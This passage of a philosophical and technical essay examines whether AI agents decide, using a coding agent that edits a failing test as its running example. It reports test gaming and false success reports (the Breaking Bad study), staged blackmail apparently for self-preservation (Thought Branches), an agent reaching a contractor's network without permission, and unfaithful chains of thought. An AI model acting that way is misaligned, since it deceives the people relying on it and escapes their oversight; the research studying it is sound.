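Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it operates in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to conversation threads, which can continue when another model takes over. Suppose a service switches models after the coding agent has opened the test file but before it makes the edit. On Chalmers's view, one agent did both, whereas on the virtual-instance view, one agent opened the file and another edited it. An investigator would need to know about the switch, because testing the first model would reveal little about why the second one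 made the edit.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation in the way a person does. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that later steps also draw on intermediate results that the model stores for each token. They tested the effect of these results in a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They altered some of the stored results from its earlier replies, left the text unchanged, and asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original results and a "language model" with the altered ones.

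The experiment, which Beckmann and Butlin call preliminary, suggests that the stored results influence later output. But it doesn't fully answer Birch. As they explain, a server can discard the results and rebuild nearly identical ones by running the same model on the transcript. In ordinary use, then, the transcript and the weights determine almost everything in the stored results. The reply does establish that a state formed at one step can affect later steps, which the commitment sense requires, but it doesn't establish that any such state is an intention.

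Another candidate is the character the model plays. Shanahan describes language models as role-playing a distribution of characters at once. Beckmann and Butlin think a few characters, such as the helpful assistant, are stable enough to be candidates for minds. If the model shifts during a conversation from the assistant to a character that claims to be conscious, the conversation contains two minds in succession on one of their proposals, but one mind whose personality changed on the virtual-instance view. The practical question for an incident report is whether the behaviour would recur. If the model edited a test after drifting into an unusual character, a new run that starts as the assistant might behave quite differently.

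### Many runs, one decision?

A single task may involve several runs. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets Claude improve his internet connection. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent that identified itself as a version of Claude had approved one of the proposed connections, but nobody can say which run it was. It is unclear whether one Claude agent acted, or eighteen, or a larger group that included the other companies' models.

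Elsewhere in the article, Arbel and colleagues discuss an agent that organises a poetry reading and picks the venue and guests without consulting anyone. They write that the "most parsimonious description is that the AI decided". That description is reasonable in the selection sense when no human made the choices. But in the home network case it is hard to tell what "the AI" refers to, and their main argument is that the law provides no reliable way to tell which AI did what.

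They propose grouping AI systems by their goals, and compare two pairs of identical twins. In the first pair, Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna for Betty's wrongdoing will not deter Betty. In the second, each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, so the law has to treat them as a unit. Similarly, many runs that pursue the same goals could count as one agent, and two runs of the same model with conflicting goals could count as two.

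This approach suits their purpose of making legal penalties effective, but it requires someone to find out what goals the runs have. A report in the selection sense can state only which run produced the tool call and which harness carried it out, and leave the number of agents open.

### Token, tool call or task

People who agree on what the agent is may still disagree about when it decided. Developers also divide the process into turns differently. Anthropic counts each round of output and tool results as a turn, so its sample session takes four turns, but the same session would be one turn under Bolin's definition, which covers everything from the user's message to the closing message.

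At the smallest scale, the system selects a token. Many tokens in a tool call are nearly forced, because once the model has output most of a file's name, the rest hardly varies. The tokens that matter are those where different actions are still reasonably likely. In the example with two tools, picking the editor makes the model more likely to edit the test, but the edit is settled only when the model names the file. An investigator needs the token probabilities to say that the agent decided at a particular token, and a log of the text alone doesn't contain them.

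Most reports describe tool calls. In such a report, "the agent decided to edit the test" means that the system could have taken a different action at that step. "The agent decided to make the test pass by changing it" describes the whole task, and it can be true or false independently of the first statement.

Suppose the coding agent faces a bug that it cannot fix. After each failed repair, it has the same three options with the same probabilities, and the task ends when it edits the test or asks the programmer. At each step, it is most likely to attempt a repair. But because the repairs never work, the task always ends in an edit or a question, and an edit is 0.24/0.09, or about 2.7, times as likely. The agent therefore edits the test in about 73% of tasks.

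An engineer who looks at single steps will report that the agent prefers to repair code, and a manager who looks at finished tasks will report that it usually changes the test. Both are right, but the manager would be wrong to add that the agent had settled on changing the test, because each step was a fresh draw with the same odds. If the harness stops the task after two tool calls, the share of tasks that end in a test edit falls to about 41%, although the model's probabilities at each step are the same.

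Something that is true of a task as a whole may not be true of any single step. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent might state its role, constraints and goals at different moments without all of them ever being active at once. Suppose the coding agent edits a test and later, when the programmer asks, correctly repeats a rule against changing tests. Its answer shows that the model can produce the rule when asked. To show that the agent edited the test in spite of the rule, she would first need to check that the rule was in the prompt for that step, and then whether it affected the probabilities.

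## Can something that runs a program, or samples at random, choose between options?

Even the selection sense of "decided" requires that a system had several actions available and that its process settled which one it took. One objection is that no computer system can meet both requirements. On this view, if the program and its input fix the output, no other action was available, and if a random draw produces the output, chance settled the action instead of the system's process.

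Both halves of this dilemma seem to fit the coding agent. In the one-token example, the model gives a probability of 0.67 to repairing the code, 0.24 to editing the test and 0.09 to asking the programmer. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. The agent repairs the code if the number is below 0.67, edits the test if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and otherwise asks. If the number is 0.80 in one run and 0.30 in another, the agent edits the test in the first and repairs the code in the second. The model computed the same probabilities both times, so the runs differed only in the number drawn. If an engineer sets the temperature to 0, there is no draw and the agent repairs the code every time, so it looks as if editing was never an option.

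The two halves also overlap, because most software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knew the seed could have predicted the edit, so a critic could treat nearly every language-model agent as deterministic, meaning that its complete state at one moment allows only one next state.

### How a deterministic program can have options

Suppose a chess program's king is in check and the rules allow three replies. The program works out where each reply would lead and scores the results. Capturing the attacker with the queen scores −6, because the program would then lose the queen. Moving the king scores 0, and blocking with a knight scores 1. The program therefore blocks, and it will make the same move whenever it runs on this position with the same settings.

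Given its code and the position, the program could not have moved its king. In another sense it could have, because the rules allowed the move and the program would have made it if that move had scored highest. This second "could" describes the program's model of the game, in which all three replies are open until the program finishes comparing them. Moving a rook diagonally is not open in that model, because the rules forbid it.

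The program's state fixes the move in advance, but the comparison is one of the deterministic steps that produce that move. Without the comparison, the program would play differently and probably worse.

A deterministic chess program may work out what would follow from moving its king even though its code guarantees that it will make a different move. Supposing that it moves the king then contradicts the facts about its code, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The program avoids this problem because the rules of chess determine the position after each move, regardless of how the program came to make it. An agent whose model of the world included its own code would need another way of settling which facts to hold fixed, and nobody has found a generally accepted one.

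*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests a way to avoid the contradiction. In their theory, an agent considers an action by supposing something that may be mathematically false. The critique suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is "the kind of agent who chooses A". That may also be false, but it is possible, since agents of that kind could exist.

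The coding agent may have no internal list of options like the chess program's. It can still decide in the selection sense, which depends on which actions were available and not on whether the agent represented them. Editing an unlocked test file is available to the agent even if it leaves the file alone, because a different prompt, such as one in which the programmer mentions that the expected value is out of date, could lead to an edit. If the harness has locked the file, no prompt will lead to an edit. A critic might object that, at temperature 0, the unlocked file is no more available than the locked one, since the agent edits neither, but an engineer can check for the difference by varying the prompt.

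### List's conditions for free will

Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. In a survey cited by the philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, almost 60% of the professional philosophers who responded called themselves compatibilists. Some of them think that free will does not require alternatives at all. List thinks it does, and he sets three conditions:

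- Intentional agency: the system can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List reconciles the second condition with determinism by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose a thousand slightly different prompts all fit the description "a programmer wants a failing test to pass, and the agent can change both the code and the test". At temperature 0, the agent repairs the code for 900 of them and edits the test for the other 100. The general description therefore allows two actions, even though each exact prompt allows only one. List holds that the alternatives relevant to free will are those open at the level where we describe a system as an agent with goals.

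Alternatives are easy to find if we leave out details. A roulette wheel also has many possible outcomes if nobody specifies how fast the ball is moving. List can answer that a roulette wheel has no goals, so it is not an agent at any level. But then his second condition adds little to the first. He himself argues that explaining something as an intentional agent already assumes that it has options, so almost everything depends on whether the first condition holds.

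List requires two things for causal control. The system would not have performed the action without the mental state, and it would have performed it again with the same state in similar circumstances. The coding agent meets the first condition if it would not have edited the test without, say, the goal of getting a quick pass. The second condition is a problem for an agent that samples. If the same prompt and internal states lead to an edit in only 24% of runs, a strict reading of the condition would put the edit outside the agent's control. A looser version might require only that the goal makes the edit more likely.

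List does not claim that any current system has free will. He proposes that we look for "good explanatory reasons" to treat a system as meeting the three conditions. An earlier draft (List 2024) set a higher standard, under which treating it that way had to be "explanatorily indispensable". Daniel Dennett sometimes defines an agent as anything we can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. List instead treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency, much as he and Dietrich treated it as evidence that preferences are real.

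The chess program is a difficult case for this test. List concedes that we can describe it as choosing the best move, but he denies it free will because we can also describe it as a function from positions to moves, without mentioning choice. He adds in a footnote that someone might object that stating the function may require the program's scoring rule, which would reintroduce the idea of choice.

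List's test gives odd results for the evaluation sense. The chess program demonstrably compares options by their results, yet it fails the test because people can explain it more simply. A language model might pass, even if it compares nothing, because no simpler explanation is practical. List would reply that he is testing for a richer capacity than comparison, and that an explanation is only evidence of that capacity. But the lack of a simpler explanation is weak evidence, since it may reflect how little people know about the system.

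*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, argues that he erases the distinction between functional autonomy and free will, and warns that developers could use his account to shift blame onto their systems. But List's account does not directly support shifting blame this way, because he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. A responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought, so he can credit apes with free will without blaming them for what they do.

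### Martela's functional free will

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela goes further than List and argues that some existing agents have what he calls functional free will (2025 paper, abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*). The test is whether an observer must assume that a system has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions in order to understand and predict it. Martela distinguishes this from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes, and he does not claim that AI agents have physical free will or are conscious.

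Martela applies the test to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He concludes that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of either one ascribes goals, alternatives and intentions to it.

Spitenik adds little evidence because Martela stipulates its behaviour. It can illustrate his concept but cannot show that any real system satisfies it. Voyager is real, but it is a strong claim that goals offer the "only viable" explanation of its behaviour. Agents of this kind combine a language model with separate units for memory, planning and execution, and an engineer could explain some of their behaviour by what each unit passes to the next. Martela could fairly answer that such an explanation would be far too long to use for predicting what Voyager will do next, but that would show only that talk of goals is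 the most convenient explanation, not that it is the only one.

List objects to the terminology because he worries that separating functional from physical free will makes the functional kind sound like a lesser version. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. Van Lier raises a different objection in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. She wants AI researchers to reserve "agent" for a system that things can be "up to", and she questions whether language models qualify. By that standard, successfully predicting Voyager's behavior from its goals would not be enough to call it an agent. We would also need to know whether the choice of goal was up to Voyager or to the people who wrote its prompts and rules.

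### What "sampling is not choosing" proves

The most direct attack on the idea that a sampled output can be a choice comes from Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Despite its title, the paper's conclusion is about moral responsibility. Its argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
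2. Such an agent needs "intrinsic intentionality" and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the things that step 2 requires.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first step by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's action expresses a commitment, so only the deceiver is open to blame.

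The second step depends on a distinction between two ways of being about something. When a woman thinks she sees a dog in her yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's kind of aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

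In the third step, Keshet defines free will by authorship and responsiveness to reasons, not by unpredictability. He says free will does not require indeterminism, so he does not use the first half of the dilemma.

Randomness enters Keshet's argument only in the fourth step, where he writes that it "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This is true, since a random draw alone makes nobody the author of anything. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on randomness. His list of sampling strategies includes greedy decoding (temperature 0), which involves no random draw. If every language model used greedy decoding, his other reasons for the fourth step would be just as strong.

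Keshet's other reasons concern meaning and commitment. He argues that training a model to predict the next token teaches it statistical regularities in language but gives it no grasp of meaning, and that text-only models have no contact with what words refer to. He thinks models that also process images and sound are still too dominated by text to avoid this problem. In his view, models that write out reasoning or compare candidate answers have it too, because they select answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons.

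Inferring what a model lacks from how it was trained is open to challenge. List quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that beliefs might help a model to predict tokens, so training for prediction could produce them as a by-product. They call the matter "largely an empirical" one. Keshet also writes that sampling is "applied only at inference", meaning when people use the finished model. That is true of training on existing text but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that the model has sampled. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train coding agents. This doesn't show that these agents grasp meanings, but anyone who argues from how they learn has to take account of this training.

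They can select and compare even if all their meaning is derived. The numbers 200 and 5 in the bank's calculator stand for losses only because the bank's staff use them that way, but the calculator still compares expected losses. Derived meaning can also be enough for a sentence to be true or false, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues about the output of language models.

In an appendix, Keshet denies that language models respond to reasons, because "statistical correlations" govern what they do. Porter (2024) treats responsiveness to reasons as a functional capacity that a deterministic language model could have. A model could be governed by statistical correlations and still have this capacity. If the coding agent stops editing tests when a note in the prompt mentions that reviewers will reject the edits, it has responded to a consideration against editing, and it may have done so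 by using statistics learned in training. Keshet would still say that the note was not a reason *for* the agent, but that objection returns to the question of intrinsic meaning.

### Choosing the odds

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In one of its standard cases, a rational player lets chance pick the action. The table illustrates this with a footballer taking a penalty, using made-up chances of her scoring, with left and right seen from her side.

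| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| She kicks left | 30% | 90% |
| She kicks right | 90% | 70% |

If she always kicks right, a goalkeeper who knows this will dive right and hold her to 70%. Always kicking left would be worse, at 30%. So suppose she kicks left with probability q. Her chance of scoring is then:

- 0.3q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.6q if the goalkeeper dives left
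- 0.9q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 + 0.2q if the goalkeeper dives right

The two are equal when q is 0.25, and she then scores 75% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives. With any other q, a goalkeeper who knew it could hold her below 75%. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. To carry it out unpredictably, she glances at the stadium clock and kicks left if the seconds show 0 to 14.

A player uses a clock to choose which way to kick, with odds she settled by comparing results. The clock shows 9, so she kicks left. She had no reason to prefer left on this occasion, but it would be strange to conclude that she decided nothing, since she decided to follow the clock and settled the odds. A random draw can therefore be part of a decision, provided that something other than the draw accounts for the odds.

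A second footballer always aims right but miskicks to the left a quarter of the time. Her record looks the same as the first player's, but her odds come from poor technique. We could tell the two apart by changing the consequences of their kicks. If an injured goalkeeper can only dive right, the first player will start kicking left every time, because kicks to the left now score 90% of the time, while the second will still kick left by accident a quarter of the time.

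The coding agent's 24% chance of editing the test could be like either player's. Comparing it to a mixed strategy does not settle which, because the odds come from the model's scores and from a temperature that an engineer may have set for other reasons. The agent also has no opponent who could exploit a predictable choice. Without one, randomising never has a higher expected utility than the best single action, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So if the agent did rank repairing the code first, a draw that makes it edit the test is more like a miskick than a strategy.

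### Which claims does the dilemma defeat?

At temperature 0 the model does not sample at random, so the critic must object to determinism instead. Raising the temperature to 0.5 increases the chance of a test edit from 0 to 0.12 without changing the model's scores. A critic who rejects both settings needs a reason that applies to both, and neither randomness nor determinism does.

In the selection sense, "the agent decided to edit the test" can be true at either setting, as long as "the agent" includes the sampler. When the action depends on a random draw, the dilemma counts against the narrower claim that the model alone decided.

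Random sampling also limits when people can claim that a system decided in the evaluation sense, which requires acting on a comparison of the options. A chess program that plays the move with the highest score does this, even if it is deterministic. But if a system ranks repairing the code first and the sampler then draws an edit instead, the system has compared the options without acting on the comparison. To say that it decided in this sense, someone would have to show that the edit, or sampling with those odds, came out best in the comparison.

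Chance does not rule out commitment or accountability either. Two friends who toss a coin between Lisbon and Oslo can settle on Oslo, book flights and stick to the plan. A manager who draws lots to choose which employee to dismiss must still answer for the dismissal, and probably for drawing lots as well. Keshet's other premises are a stronger objection to the claim that an AI agent decided in these two senses. If he is right that language models cannot make commitments or own their actions, they do not decide in either sense, whatever their sampling temperature.

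The dilemma would also apply to people. List quotes Dennett's remark that each of us is "made of mindless robots and nothing else", meaning our cells. Either the state of a person's brain and surroundings fixes what she does next, or some of it is due to chance. Some philosophers therefore deny that anyone has free will. They can consistently say that AI agents never really choose, but they cannot use the dilemma to distinguish agents from the engineers who build them.

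Keshet's account is meant to count people as able to choose, because their thoughts mean something to them. He allows that this intrinsic meaning may have a purely physical basis, so he cannot exclude language models just because they are physical systems following rules. He would have to identify what brains do that gives thoughts their meaning, and then show that no language model does it.

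## Can the point of decision be found inside a language model, and do its stated reasons report it?

A log of the coding agent's run doesn't show when the alternatives to editing the test became unlikely. Researchers look for that point by rerunning the model from successive places in its text, predicting its action from its internal activations, or changing those activations to see whether the action changes.

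### Rerunning the agent from each sentence

The first method, resampling, needs no access to the model's internals. Suppose the coding agent writes eight sentences before it edits the test. An investigator keeps the first sentence, deletes the rest and lets the model continue 100 times, counting how many continuations end in a test edit. She then keeps the first two sentences and repeats the procedure, and so on. With invented numbers, she might find this:

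| Text she keeps | Reruns that edit the test |
|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 18% |
| Sentences 1 to 5 | 20% |
| Sentences 1 to 6, ending "The expected value looks like a typo" | 90% |
| Sentences 1 to 7 | 93% |
| Sentences 1 to 8 | 99% |

With 100 reruns, chance could move the 20% figure by about eight points either way. That could explain the difference between 18% and 20%, but the jump to 90% is too large to be chance. This suggests the edit was largely settled at the sixth sentence, although one rerun in ten still went another way.

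The 20% is an average over everything the model might have written next. Suppose the model calls the value a typo in one continuation out of eight, and 90% of those continuations end in an edit, compared with 10% of the others. The average is then 0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.20. So the fair comparison is between the 90% edit rate with the typo sentence and the 10% rate with another sentence in its place.

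These numbers do not show that the agent edited the test *because* the value looked like a typo. The sentence may have mattered only because it was the first to mention changing the test, and "Editing the test would be quickest" might have had the same effect. To test the stated reason, the investigator could add a note to the prompt from the programmer confirming the expected value. If the agent finds another justification and edits just as often, the edit did not depend on the value looking like a typo. She would also need a control, such as a note confirming an unrelated value, because any note from the programmer might change the agent's behaviour.

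In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this method on DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and they reran the model 100 times from each sentence. They treated an answer as settled once more than 98% of reruns gave it, a standard the invented agent meets only at its eighth sentence. Sentences that stated a plan or went back on an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that did arithmetic.

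In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first on course to answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero does not count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal, and the share of reruns with the right answer rose sharply. Earlier researchers interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer, but doing so at this point misses the change because the model has not yet done the calculation. A run can therefore change course well before the answer is available.

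Resampling can also test a motive that a model states. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a staged scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to save themselves. Some chains of thought include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence. When they deleted an idea and it reappeared later in the text, they deleted it again until it no longer appeared.

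Removing the survival sentences hardly changed what the models did. The researchers measured a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, of about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, that is roughly the difference between 50% and 53%. The typo sentence in the invented example would score about 1.8. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had a larger effect. Something like self-preservation might still have influenced the models without appearing in the text, because resampling tests only the effect of the written sentences.

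Researchers who write replacement sentences by hand may miss real effects. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern, blackmail rates barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases ended the blackmail.

Sometimes a model's answer has no single point of decision. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They picked chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first sentence, the first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and reran the model 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The hint seems to have influenced many small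 steps, including how often the model reconsidered, since it wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint.

### Predicting the action before the model writes

If nearly every rerun from the prompt alone edited the test, the investigator would conclude that the edit was settled before the model wrote anything. Resampling would not tell her what inside the model had settled it. Probing looks for signs of the coming action in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. Building a probe takes four steps:

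1. Run the model on many tasks and record its activations at a chosen point, such as just before the chain of thought begins.
2. Label each record with what the model went on to do.
3. Fit a simple formula, p = σ(w·x), that turns the activations x into a probability. The fitting chooses the weights w, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Check the formula's predictions on tasks that played no part in the fitting.

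Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC. For tool calls, this is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ended in a tool call than to a randomly chosen run that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means perfect separation.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests that a model could handle with or without a tool. Before the models generated any reasoning tokens, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped early in the chain of thought but were close to 1 by its end. The action predicted at the start matched the one predicted at the end more than 80% of the time.

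This shows that the action was predictable, but not necessarily that the model had settled on it. Some requests came with no suitable tool. A probe that detected whether a suitable tool was on the list would predict most actions well, even if the model had not yet chosen. We therefore need to know how well someone could predict the action from the text alone.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, includes such a baseline and gets a different result. A predictor that used only the text scored 0.631. Probes at three points up to three quarters of the way through the chain of thought scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which is statistically no better. At the end, the score jumped to 0.976. The decision seems to have formed late, though the paper warns that a probe at the end may just pick up a conclusion the model has already written.

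Task difficulty may partly explain why such results differ. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They compared a probe with a monitor, a second language model that checked whether the chain of thought so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the final answer early in the chain of thought, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved as the model wrote.

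Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the course of the text. A gap near 0 means that both improved at about the same rate, as they should if the model works out its answer while writing.

| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Stopping a model as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier test and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy. Much of the later reasoning on easy questions therefore had little effect on the answer. If coding agents behave similarly, an investigator might be able to predict a test edit as early as the error message when the bug is simple, but only late in the chain of thought when the bug is hard.

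An agent can also settle into a course of action over several tool calls. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly on questions that it answered by searching for information. The more similar its activations were across runs at the fourth step, the less the runs varied overall. But the correlation was only −0.35, so similarity at that step accounts for about 12% of the variation, far too little to tell when a decision was made in any one run. They also point out that the runs can all agree and still be wrong.

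Another limit of probes, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states, is that they test whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. The bank's payment software might store the name of every shop without using it to block payments. A probe could recover the name from the software's memory, but changing the name would not affect which payments the software blocks.

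### Changing the activations

Intervention adds the missing test, by altering the activations and observing what happens. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from runs that ended in a tool call and subtracted the average from runs that did not. The difference is a direction v. They then replaced the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from a tool call. At the strongest settings, the following shares of runs changed their action, out of 100 runs in each case:

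| Model and test | From a tool call to none | From none to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction. This is good evidence that the tool-call direction influences the choice, but weaker evidence about when the models make it. The researchers kept adding the direction while the models wrote, so the choice may have changed during the reasoning.

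Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, intervened on an agent whose choice closely resembles the one in the running example. The agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, was told to make contradictory tests pass without modifying them, which is impossible to do honestly. The researchers had the model write 1,774 short stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. None involved cheating. They then subtracted the average activations for the stories that went well from those for the stories that went badly, which gave a direction for a task going badly.

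On one coding task, the agent changed or deleted a test in 97% of runs. Subtracting the direction cut this to 39%. On another task, adding it raised the rate from 41% to 87%. On the first task, a random direction left the rate unchanged, while a direction for nostalgia lowered it to 83% and one for desperation lowered it to 64%. So a state connected with failure made cheating more likely, beyond the general effect of disturbing the model.

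But the study does not locate a point of decision. No level of this state always led to cheating, and 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. The interventions were also about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat. When the researchers doubled the strength of the intervention, cheating on the first task fell to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. The agent had stopped cheating because it could no longer recognise failure, which counting the cheats alone would not have shown.

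An intervention is stronger evidence about timing when it works at one point in the text and not at others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it already had representations of possible rhyme words at the line break before the second line. Swapping these representations at the line break changed how the second line ended, but making the same change at other tokens had no effect. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar signs of planning in 23 models with public weights.

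In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a more general technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the technique finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the direction for "fight" was active in Claude before it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had been shaping the earlier words.

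Another of their experiments comes closer to an ordinary decision. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model then had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and answer with one letter. Words such as "repeat" were active after a happy outcome, and words such as "switch" after a sad one. Swapping them reversed the choice in both cases. This is strong evidence of an internal state that selects an action, but it doesn't establish that the model decided in the evaluation sense, because the model could have linked "happy" with "repeat" without comparing what A and B would bring.

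The researchers also tested the technique on 50 factual prompts with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Do the stated reasons name what moved the choice?

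Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the factors that led to the answer. To test this, they usually give a model a question with and without a hint, find cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Esakkiraja and colleagues recount that by 2023, Miles Turpin and others had shown that models could follow hidden cues and leave them out of their explanations.

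Recent measurements of faithfulness still depend heavily on how it is checked. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a checker built on Claude Sonnet rated reasoning models as faithful 69.7% of the time, while a combination of text patterns and another model gave 82.6%. For hints designed to test sycophancy, the two differed by 43 percentage points. Models also acknowledged hints more often in their chain of thought than in their answer to the user, so someone who reads only an agent's answer may miss a factor that appears in its reasoning.

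Mentioning a hint does not prove that it changed the answer, since a model might mention one only to dismiss it. Interventions avoid this problem because the researchers know what they changed. In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music. When the researchers added the tool-call direction, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the user must want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

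Two other language models judged how the text had changed in such cases. On the When2Call test, they agreed about 58 runs in which the intervention had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call. In 53 of these, they found that the chain of thought contained invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call. But there is little reason to expect a chain of thought to report a change that researchers made to the model's activations from outside. The experiment shows that a model can produce a fluent justification for an action that had another cause, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

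The agent in *Breaking Bad* justified its edits in the same way whether the researchers had made cheating more or less likely. For example, it wrote that the test contained a typo. This explanation had some basis, since the tests did contradict themselves, but it left out the state that had changed how likely the agent was to cheat. The typo sentence in the invented example could likewise describe the test fairly without fully explaining the edit.

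A model may also use different representations to do something and to report on it. In an experiment from Anthropic's July 2026 paper, Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke them at about the right column. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46. They then replaced the model's representations of values in the forties with those of values in the sixties. Its answer changed to 65 but its line breaks stayed where they were, so the answer depended on a representation that the model did not need for breaking lines.

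Models can sometimes describe their choices accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) taught models to weigh attributes in particular ways when making decisions, then asked them to report the weights. Their reports were accurate, and further training improved them, even for decisions the models had not learned in this way. Stated reasons are therefore not always invented, but they need to be checked against something other than the model's own account.

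### Could people meet the same standard?

People also give reasons that did not influence their choices. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they did not give its position as a reason, and when asked, they denied that it had mattered. Psychologists call it confabulation when people invent an explanation and sincerely believe it.

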